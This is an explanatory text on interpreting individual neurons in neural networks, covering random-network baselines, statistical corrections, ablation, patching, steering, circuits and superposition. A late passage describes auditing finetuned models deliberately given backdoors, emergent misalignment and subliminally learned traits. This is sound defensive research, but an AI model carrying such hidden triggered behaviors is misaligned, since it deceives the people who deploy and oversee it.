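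A control experiment by Heap and colleagues suggests why. When they replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a feature can respond to just one word, which makes it very easy to describe. Features of the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens, while in later layers those of the trained networks responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't prove that the features come from learned computation, but they don't claim that features of trained models are meaningless.

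*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. Autoencoders with some of their weights frozen at random values came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones at predicting concepts from a few features. Measuring a feature's effect on the model's output may be a better way to tell random features from real ones. Paulo and colleagues found that random features had no describable effect on the output even in late layers, whereas the effects of trained features became easier to explain there.

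Individual units show similar results. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that in untrained image networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in one layer responded significantly more to faces than to other images. The study counted each position in a channel as a separate unit. At its significance level of 0.001, chance alone would produce about 43 significant units, only half of them favoring faces, which is too few to explain the 250. Finding a face neuron in a trained network therefore doesn't show that training created it.

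### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to track the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem and a worse one. In its experiment, a copy of BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and the main directions of variation in each layer were compared with whether the review was positive. Several directions correlated with sentiment at the 5% significance level. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove these results, but a linear probe could also predict sentiment better than chance. That result was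 real, because the words in a review carry its sentiment and random layers preserve much of the information about which words went in.

The paper's remedy is to run the whole method on many randomized networks as well as the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of randomized networks. If 4 of 100 match the trained network's score, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. When the paper applied this to BERT with 100 randomized copies, sentiment probes on every trained layer easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. This doesn't mean that the other layers lack the information. It means that a probe's accuracy there is no evidence that training put it there.

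To test a neuron's label in this way, a researcher would have to search for the best label again in each randomized network. Scoring the original label on random neurons would be too easy a comparison, because that label was chosen from many candidates to fit the original neuron, not the random ones. Narrower tests include rotating a layer's activations to see whether the neuron basis matters, and randomizing a single block to see what that block contributes. Neither requires retraining.

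Several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. The paper considers this the deeper problem, and comparisons with randomized networks can't solve it. If every striped thing in a dataset is a zebra, the labels "zebra" and "stripes" get identical scores on every metric, and both could easily beat a random network. More images of the same kind wouldn't help. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, together with the uncertainty, and then looking for a question on which their predictions differ. It exempts exploratory work from these rules, which is reasonable because researchers have to propose a label before they can test it.

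### Testing thousands of neurons at once

At the 5% level, about one wrong label in 20 passes a test by luck. This matters little for the 20 labels that Dalal and colleagues tested, because 19 passed and only about one would have if all of them were wrong. But if someone tested a label for each of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and every label were wrong, almost 23,000 would still pass.

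The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false pass below 5%. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses it to look for neurons that respond to particular concepts in models of tabular data. For the Llama model, each label would need a p-value of about one in nine million to pass, and the dead salmon test would need more than nine million randomized networks to produce a p-value that small.

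The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false passes among the labels that pass. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to compare groups of neurons with random groups. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p_k ≤ k × 0.05 / m

and accepts the first k results. Suppose five labels have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Bonferroni would accept only the first, and no correction at all would accept four. If a tenth of the Llama neurons beat every randomized network, the limit for them would be 0.005, which needs only 199 randomized networks. The 5% figure is approximate for neurons, because the basic guarantee assumes independent tests and neurons in the same model are related.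 *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) applies the same procedure to random directions, much as geneticists screen thousands of genes for a link to a disease.

Choosing the best of many labels for one neuron creates the same problem, because the winner is partly the label that got lucky on those images. Yan and colleagues calculate how far a measured score can be from its true value when there are |C| candidate labels. For IoU, the error is at most

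√[ ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) ]

with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of images on which the neuron fires or the label is true. "Black labrador" has an IoU of 0.45 based on 110 such images. If it were the only candidate, the margin at 95% confidence would be 0.13. If it were the best of 1,000 candidates, the margin would be 0.22, so its true IoU could be as low as 0.23. This is a worst-case bound, and the real error is usually smaller. Scoring the winner on new images avoids the penalty for the search, because only one label is then being tested.

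Yan and colleagues also measure how much a label depends on which images are used. They randomly resample the dataset 100 times, label the neuron on each sample, and report the smallest set of labels that covers at least 95 of the 100 results. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's, which included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

A label can also pass every correction and still be of little use. If "dog" had nothing to do with our neuron, the chance that all 100 of its firings would be on dogs would be less than one in 10¹⁰⁰. The association is beyond doubt, but the neuron still doesn't fire on nine out of ten dogs.

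## Testing what a neuron does by changing its activation

A label that passes all of these checks is still only a claim about when the neuron fires. To find out what the neuron does, researchers change its activation while the network runs and see how the output changes. They can remove the activation, copy in a value from another input, or raise or lower it. This gives evidence about cause and effect that a collection of top-activating images can't. But it can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, where the network may behave differently than it normally does.

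### Removing an activation

Removing an activation is called ablation. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset. The choice between them can change the conclusion about what the neuron does. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 6 on photographs of crosswalks and 5 on all others. If crosswalks appear in 5% of photographs, its average is 5.05. If the network adds twice the activation to its score for "street", zero ablation lowers that score by 12 on a crosswalk photograph, while mean ablation lowers it by 1.9.

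| Photograph | Activation | Change in score, zero ablation | Change in score, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 6 | −12 | −1.9 |
| No crosswalk | 5 | −10 | +0.1 |

Zero ablation makes the neuron look vital for every photograph, but most of the change comes from removing a constant activation of 5 that carries no information about crosswalks. The problem is worse in a deeper network, because training fitted the later layers to activations of 5 and 6, and they may respond erratically to a 0. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses mean ablation for its main results for this reason.

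Mean ablation can also produce unnatural values. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, its average of 5 never occurs. The result also depends on the dataset used to compute the average. If a neuron's activation is 6 on every crosswalk photograph and the dataset contains only such photographs, the average is also 6, so mean ablation has no effect on them.

### When other neurons cover for the loss

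A neuron can contribute to a network's output even if removing that neuron alone changes nothing. For example, a small network might output min(1, h1 + h2), where h1 and h2 are the activations of two neurons, each 1 on crosswalks and 0 otherwise. On crosswalks, removing either neuron leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the output.

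Later parts of a network can also compensate when a neuron's contribution is removed. For example, a transformer divides the residual stream by its overall size before each block. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, this division enlarges everything that remains in it.

Ablating neurons in groups reveals backups of this kind, but the effect of a group is not the sum of its members' effects. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) studied this in language models doing arithmetic. Ablating different influential units often changed many of the same answers, and one unit could account for most of its group's effect. If removing any one of ten units breaks the same 30 answers, the separate effects add up to 300, but removing all ten together breaks only 30. Removing the units the researchers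 had located also corrected up to 72.8% of wrong arithmetic answers, so a changed answer doesn't always mean the network has lost an ability. Their units were coordinates of the MLP block's output rather than its hidden neurons, but the warning about adding up effects applies to both.

A group ablation is easiest to interpret when it has little effect. For example, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the MLP blocks of a Qwen model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

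### Do class-selective neurons matter more?

A class-selective neuron fires much more on one class of image than on the others. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor predictor of a neuron's importance and may even be harmful. They ablated units and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095, and ablating many of the highly selective units had almost no impact. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating the more selective channels tended to do less damage. Early layers produced most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

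Bau and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They reported that removing a few units from an image classifier damaged its recognition of one class.

The two findings are compatible because Morcos and colleagues measured the network's overall performance, while Bau and colleagues measured its performance on one class. In a classifier with 100 equally common classes, a neuron whose removal cuts accuracy on one class from 80% to 40% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured how removing units affected accuracy on each class and found that most units contribute mainly to a subset of classes. Units were also more specialized than random directions in the same layer, but only slightly more important for overall accuracy.

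Dilution among many classes can't be the whole explanation, since CIFAR-10 has only ten. The same loss there would lower overall accuracy by 4 points, a noticeable drop. Gains in other classes may hide some of the damage. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) describes earlier work in which ablating selective units hurt some classes and helped others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. For instance, a network that labels fewer images "wolf" might classify more huskies correctly.

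Redundancy probably matters too. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a follow-up study that confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues when it removed single units, but found signs that selectivity is beneficial when it removed units cumulatively. The paper also points out that ablation can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them. To test that, researchers have to change the training, for example by adding a penalty that raises or lowers selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* concludes that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training data, so ablating neurons in the finished network could miss this early role.

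### Copying an activation from another input

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, as Huang and colleagues did with prompts about different years. The neuron produces the copied value on a real input, which avoids the most obvious problem with ablation. But the rest of the run is still based on the second input. If one neuron now represents "plural" while hundreds of others represent "singular", the combination may be as unnatural as setting the neuron to zero.

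The direction of copying also matters. In the min(1, h1 + h2) network, copying h1's value from a photograph without a crosswalk into a run on a crosswalk photograph has no effect, because h2 keeps the output at 1. Copying in the other direction raises the output from 0 to 1. The first test shows that h1 isn't necessary for an output of 1, and the second shows that it is sufficient. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could underestimate or overestimate h1's role.

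Patching often identifies large groups of neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* compared activations to find neurons responsible for a language model's safe behavior, then patched them to test their effect. It identified about 5% of neurons as "safety neurons", which would be about 23,000 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Successfully patching so many neurons shows roughly where the behavior depends on the network's activations, but not what each neuron contributes.

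### Reading an output vector

Each intervention described so far requires running the network again. A quicker way to predict a transformer neuron's effect is to repeat the earlier dot-product calculation for "John" with every token in the vocabulary and rank the results. Researchers call this projection onto the vocabulary the logit lens. When the neuron's activation is positive, it directly promotes the tokens at the top of the list. When the activation is negative, as it is when neuron 2760 promotes "John", it promotes the tokens at the bottom.

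The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. This works reasonably well near the end of a network but often gives meaningless lists in earlier layers, where later blocks still have a lot of processing to do. In July 2026 Anthropic published a refinement, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer affects the final layer, on average:

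J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Here h_layer is the residual-stream vector at one token, and h_final is the final-layer vector at the same token or a later one. Each entry of the matrix J describes how much, on average, one coordinate of h_final changes when one coordinate of h_layer changes. The average covers many pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's original training text. To read a neuron's output vector w, we multiply it by J and then project the result onto the vocabulary as before.

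Suppose a toy residual stream has two coordinates, the token vectors are (1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 1) for "Italy", and a neuron's output vector is (1, 0). The logit lens gives "Rome" a score of 1 and "Italy" a score of 0. If later layers turn an added (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9) on average, the J-lens gives "Rome" 0.2 and "Italy" 0.9. The neuron mainly promotes "Italy", so the logit lens is wrong to rank "Rome" first.

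Averaging over prompts separates a vector's general tendency from its effect in any one prompt. But a neuron that promotes a word in some contexts and suppresses it in others could get a score near zero. A derivative describes small changes, so it may mispredict the effect of a very strong activation. The basic J-lens covers only concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary, and its lists are noisy in roughly the first third of the model. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside reviewer, predicts that the J-lens will have limited practical uses, such as generating hypotheses when a model behaves strangely. A neuron's list of promoted tokens likewise suggests a hypothesis about the neuron's effect, which researchers can test by changing its activation on real prompts.

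### Pushing an activation up or down

Steering means setting a neuron's activation to a chosen value or adding a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream. For one neuron at one token, these are equivalent, because raising the activation by 3 adds three times the output vector. If raising a neuron's activation makes a model write about smallpox, the output vector can have that effect at that strength, but it may have a different effect at the strengths the neuron normally reaches.

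In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that made a language model do a different task at each of four strengths. One task was writing with negative sentiment. This result conflicts with many researchers' assumption that a direction in a model's activations stands for one concept and that moving further along it means more of that concept. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered toward their own task but, when added together, steered toward an unrelated third.

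One objection is that Hewitt optimized these vectors to behave strangely, whereas a neuron's output vector comes from ordinary training. Hewitt replies that nobody has a good definition of a "natural" steering vector, and that vectors trained to steer work better than supposedly natural ones. The experiments show that a model can respond to the same direction in unrelated ways at different strengths, though they don't show that neurons behave this way. Researchers should therefore test a neuron at several strengths, including values that it reaches on real text.

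The *Neuron Persona Library* steers each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, first up and then down, and asks the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

The pushes were very strong. The library adds c times the neuron's output vector w to the residual stream, where

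c = ± α × r / ‖w‖

Here r is the typical length of the residual-stream vector after that layer, ‖w‖ is the length of w, and α starts at 1.25, so the added vector is at first longer than a typical residual-stream vector at that point. If r = 100 and ‖w‖ = 2, adding it would be equivalent to raising the neuron's activation by 62.5, which is a very large change for a neuron whose activation usually stays between −3 and 3. If a reply was incoherent, the procedure retried with α at 1.0, 0.75 and then 0.5, and kept the coherent reply with the highest α. Different neurons' entries may therefore come from different values of α.

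The library's results come from a single prompt, and a neuron may act differently on others. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed depending only on which other prompts the computer processed in the same batch. Clear personas were more stable, with 536 of 580 reproduced across three batch layouts. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted the replies into categories, and no human has checked its labels.

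The library is a good place to find neurons worth studying, but the smallpox reply doesn't show that neuron 271 normally has anything to do with viruses. Researchers could test this by looking at the texts that activate the neuron and ablating it on prompts about disease. Adding random vectors of the same length would also show how many personas appear after any sufficiently large change to a model's activations.

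### Knowledge neurons

Researchers have also used interventions to argue that particular neurons store particular facts. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a small set of "knowledge neurons" expresses each fact, such as the capital of a country. They used an attribution method to find these neurons, and reported that suppressing them made the model less likely to state the fact, while amplifying them made it more likely. Sovrano and colleagues list this among several methods for locating and editing neurons that influence a fact, with the aim of preserving the model's other abilities.

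In 2024, Niu and colleagues called the idea that specific neurons store facts an oversimplification at best. They found that the same editing methods could also change how a model handles grammar, which is not usually considered factual knowledge. They accept that the weights store complex patterns but deny that these patterns amount to knowledge. They dispute the interpretation of the interventions more than the interventions themselves. An edit can change the answer to a question because the neurons help produce a certain word in a certain kind of sentence, even if they don't store the fact. Telling these explanations apart requires testing other sentences that depend on the fact. More recently, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which is also evidence against the fact being stored only in a small set of neurons.

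### A hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Some behaviors depend on a fairly small set of neurons. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. They gave the model pairs of incomplete sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured the difference between its scores for "are" and "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each of four kinds of sentence, they used 300 pairs to choose the neurons and 40 others to test them.

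The researchers tested each candidate circuit in two ways, by ablating every neuron outside it and by ablating only the neurons inside it. Let m be the score difference between the right and wrong verb. Then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit left − m with all neurons ablated) / (m of the full model − m with all neurons ablated)

Completeness uses the same formula, but with m measured after ablating only the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, if m is 4 for the full model, 0.5 with all neurons ablated, 3.65 with only the circuit left and 0.85 with only the circuit removed, faithfulness is 3.15/3.5 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.35/3.5 = 0.1. Completeness tests whether neurons outside the circuit can do the same job. If they can, the circuit could still be fully faithful, but removing it would change m very little.

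Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would take too long, so Arora and colleagues first estimated each neuron's importance with a method called RelP:

score = (activation on the original sentence − activation on the changed one) × slope

The slope is how fast m changes as the neuron's activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 2 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and the slope is 0.4, its score is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Ordinary gradients can be misleading, as in the earlier example with a ceiling, and integrated gradients is slow and noisy in deep networks. RelP instead replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the given sentence. It treats the attention weights, the size used for rescaling and part of the SwiGLU gate as constants.

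For example, the earlier SwiGLU neuron has a gate input of 2 and a second projection of −0.5. Swish(2) is 2 × 0.88, and RelP holds the 0.88 fixed. The activation is then 0.88 × 2 × −0.5 = −0.88, a product of two inputs. Crediting each input with the whole product would give a total of −1.76, twice the real activation, so RelP halves the gradient through each input. Each then gets −0.44, and the two add up to −0.88. Applying the same rule throughout the network keeps the total score the same from layer to layer. The whole calculation takes one backward pass, compared with ten for the researchers' version of integrated gradients.

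The final tests ablated neurons in the original model, so errors in this approximation could make the researchers miss a better circuit but couldn't make a bad one look good. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP block's output needed about 100 times as many units. With RelP, neuron circuits were about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

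Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two tokens as two units, so 100 units may be fewer than 100 distinct neurons. They also ablated only MLP neurons, so the attention blocks could still move information from the subject to the verb. Even so, the result is strong evidence that the MLP part of this computation is concentrated in few neurons. But subject-verb agreement is a narrow task with a choice between two words, and most of what people want to understand in a language model is much more complicated.

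### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues applied RelP to 50 questions of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These questions had no matching sentence to compare with, so the researchers compared each activation with zero instead. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257 neurons for the Dallas question.

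The researchers hand-picked 23 of these neurons whose automatic descriptions, from Transluce's database, seemed especially meaningful. The 23 formed six groups, which concerned capitals, states, Texas, Dallas, saying the name of a capital, and saying "Austin". The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Changing the "state" group had no effect on the model's top answer, but changing any of the other five altered it in a way that fit the group's description. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

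These groups look neater than the full circuit because the researchers chose their members by description and left out the other 234 neurons. They also chose a multiplier for each group, which gave every group several chances to produce the expected answer. A test of one neuron on all 50 questions is more convincing. Neuron 8079 in layer 23, at its negative pole, has a description about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value, the researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". That range stays fairly close to the neuron's normal activation, so the result is better evidence about its ordinary role than the result of a change as large as the whole residual stream would be.

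### Neurons as ready-made tools

If individual neurons have predictable effects, people could use them without training a probe or sparse autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap tested this in open-weight models. For each task, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the texts that activated them most, their automatically generated descriptions, and the J-lens readouts of their output vectors. Together, these sources cover both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream.

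The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, so a classifier is the better choice when good labels are plentiful. Neurons are more attractive when a new kind of harmful text appears and nobody has collected examples yet. Steering by adding the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons need no additional training, but choosing them by description requires that someone has already described them, as Transluce did for Llama.

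The third use was auditing finetuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Finetuning starts from the base model's weights, so an auditor can compare each neuron with the same neuron in the base model. Sparse autoencoders are harder to use for this because, as Arora and colleagues point out, applying learned features throughout a model's training takes additional computation.

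Shone and Dunlap tried the comparison on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden problems. Some had backdoors, which are behaviors that only a certain trigger sets off. Others had emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly more widely. Others had picked up traits from training data that seems unrelated to those traits, which is called subliminal learning. Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors, and Shone and Dunlap also built methods that find them from the weights. They conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had before it, which would explain why descriptions written for the base model remain useful. In these tests the base model was available and the hidden behavior was known to exist, so the job would be harder for an auditor who has only the finetuned model and doesn't know whether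 anything is wrong with it.

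## Handling neurons that respond to several unrelated things

All of these uses are easier when a neuron has one meaning, but many neurons seem to have several. The classic example is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argued that it wasn't detecting a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because images synthesized to activate it showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Researchers reconsidered this interpretation in 2026.

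Neurons like these make a network's computation much harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can examine those separately.

In *PURE* (2024), Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues estimated how common neurons that respond to several unrelated things are in one layer. For each of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most, split them into two clusters, and measured how far apart the clusters were in CLIP's representation. The clusters were clearly separate for a few hundred neurons, while most of the others seemed to have one main meaning.

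Whether things look unrelated may also depend on the observer, as Tigges and colleagues argue. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), neuron 1506 in that layer responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Dreyer and colleagues seem to describe the same neuron's images as white spots on dark round objects or on bird wings, which sounds much less arbitrary.

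### Fitting three concepts into two neurons

Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation for it. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap, so some neurons must respond to several concepts. People often merge the two ideas. Feldhus and Kopf call polysemanticity a consequence of superposition, whereas *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* more carefully calls superposition one hypothesized cause.

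Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts: cat, car and clock. We can give them three directions 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), clock = (−0.5, −0.87)

The neurons' activations are the sum of the directions of the concepts that are present. These two neurons have no activation function, to keep the arithmetic simple. A later layer reads each concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction, then applying ReLU.

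| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout (cat, car, clock) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Clock | −0.5 | −0.87 | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so it is polysemantic. The overlap does no harm when one concept is present, because the errors it causes are negative and ReLU removes them. When two are present, each one's readout is half what it should be, and when all three are present, they cancel out.

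This is a good arrangement if the concepts are rare. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others, and we measure the squared error of the final readout. The error is 0.5 when two concepts are present and 3 when all three are, so on average it is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give cat and car a neuron each and ignore clocks. This produces an error of 1 whenever a clock appears, so the average error is p. If p is 0.01, superposition has an average error of about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for ignoring clocks. If p is 0.5, superposition is slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.5. Superposition does better with rare concepts because its errors occur only when concepts appear together, which becomes uncommon much faster than the concepts themselves. The advantage also depends on ReLU, because without it even a concept appearing alone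 would leave two errors of −0.5. The average error at p = 0.01 would then be 0.015, which is worse than ignoring clocks.

### What the toy models showed

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to see whether they would learn such arrangements on their own. Each network had to compress a list of numbers, most of them zero, into a smaller layer and then reconstruct the list. Each number stood for a concept. Networks without ReLU never represented more concepts than the layer had dimensions. Networks with ReLU also stayed within that limit when concepts were common, but they represented more as concepts became rarer. With two dimensions and five equally important concepts, each active 5% of the time, the best solution was to arrange the concepts in a regular pentagon. Other networks placed concepts in opposite pairs, triangles or tetrahedrons, and changes between arrangements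 were often abrupt.

When Elhage and colleagues also applied ReLU to the small layer, which gives it a privileged basis, some neurons represented a single concept and others represented several, sometimes in the same network. More neurons were polysemantic when the concepts were rarer. Networks also tended to overlap concepts that never occur together and to separate ones that often do.

*Zoom In* describes a possible case of this in a real network, InceptionV1, where a neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars using wheels below and windows above. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs instead of building another car detector. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons, and that later layers can tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. The mixing is hard to explain as a failure to distinguish cars from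 dogs, because the network had already separated them in the earlier layer.

The toy models show that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but their data was designed to consist of rare, separate concepts, and the training rewarded recovering all of them. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

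A network could mix concepts within a neuron even when it has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Suppose a cat produces the activations (1, 1) in two neurons, and a car produces (1, 0). The first neuron responds to both, but a later layer can still recover the two concepts exactly. The second activation gives the cat, and the first minus the second gives the car. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemanticity to this freedom to represent concepts along directions that don't match individual neurons, while accepting that activation functions make a network more likely to align concepts with neurons.

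Concepts might also not correspond to directions. A neuron could have an activation of 1 for cats and 2 for cars, and later neurons could separate them with thresholds. Or the network might memorize an arbitrary code for each item. Ten neurons that are each on or off can give 1,024 items a unique pattern, but each neuron would fire on half of the items for no describable reason.

Training can favor mixed meanings even when superposition is impossible. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with one neuron that is either on or off. The text contains four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly, but in the other contexts three tokens remain equally likely, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires on A and B, two tokens remain equally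 likely in every context, so the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The paper also describes real models trained with only one neuron active at a time, which rules out superposition, and their neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the concepts lie along axes that don't line up with individual neurons, researchers only need to find the right rotation or other linear map. If there are more concepts than neurons, no such map can give each concept its own axis, so researchers need a set of directions larger than the number of neurons.

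### Giving one neuron several descriptions

One response is to keep the neuron and describe each of its meanings separately. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, take 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, group them into five clusters by meaning, and ask a language model to describe each cluster. They then have a model write ten passages that fit each description. The score is an AUROC that measures how well the neuron's activation separates these passages from random ones, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

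| Units described | One description, earlier method | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope autoencoder features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasize the last column, where the gains for neurons look large, but taking the best of five scores raises the result even if the descriptions are worthless. With only ten matching passages, each score has a standard error of about 0.09, so the best of five descriptions unrelated to the neuron would average about 0.61. The scores of 0.85 and 0.71 are higher, so PRISM usually finds at least one good description. But the average matters more here, because the purpose is to list several things that each activate the neuron. On average, PRISM's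 descriptions are no better than single ones, and for Llama they are close to chance.

*NeuronScope* starts with a deliberately broad description of a neuron, splits it into separate conditions, and groups similar ones. An agent then rewrites each group's description up to five times, keeping changes that better predict the neuron's activations. In three language models, the method found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, depending on the layer. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 over the method's own first drafts. The paper compares its results with single descriptions only through examples, so the size of any gain over single descriptions is unknown.

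Splitting can go wrong, as it does in one of these examples, neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. The single description mentions particular US cities, such as Corvallis and Stillwater, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope's three descriptions are the token "Rolla", towns known for notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. These are narrower and broader versions of one idea, so the number of descriptions can exceed the number of unrelated meanings. The single description arguably captures the idea better.

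### Splitting a neuron by what feeds it

Dreyer and colleagues separate a neuron's meanings by looking at which earlier neurons caused it to fire. For each of its 100 most activating images, they score every neuron i in the layer below:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂A/∂Aᵢ

Suppose a neuron adds the activations of a cat-face detector and a car-front detector. If we score how much each detector contributes to the neuron's activation, a cat image might give the scores (3, 0) and a car image (0, 3). Clustering the scores separates the two kinds of image, and each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron". The method assigns each new image to the nearest cluster. It doesn't change the network or require labels for the meanings. In ResNet-50, it separated images of lipsticks from images of wild boars, and printed letters from orcas.

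Dreyer and colleagues compared this with clustering the images by all the activations in the neuron's own layer. Their method's clusters were better separated, as measured with CLIP, and nearly as good as those from DINOv2, a large image model whose visual groupings they treated as near-ideal. Clustering by activations is easily affected by whatever else is in the picture. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, two images came out as very different because one had an airplane and the other a boat. The comparison didn't test how much the clusters help people describe the neuron or predict its behavior.

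The clustering also returns however many groups someone asks for, even if the neuron has one meaning. And separate inputs don't prove that meanings are unrelated. According to Olah and colleagues, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads through separate pathways, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. Splitting such a neuron by its inputs would probably give two groups, even though "dog head" describes the whole neuron well.

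### Replacing neurons with learned features

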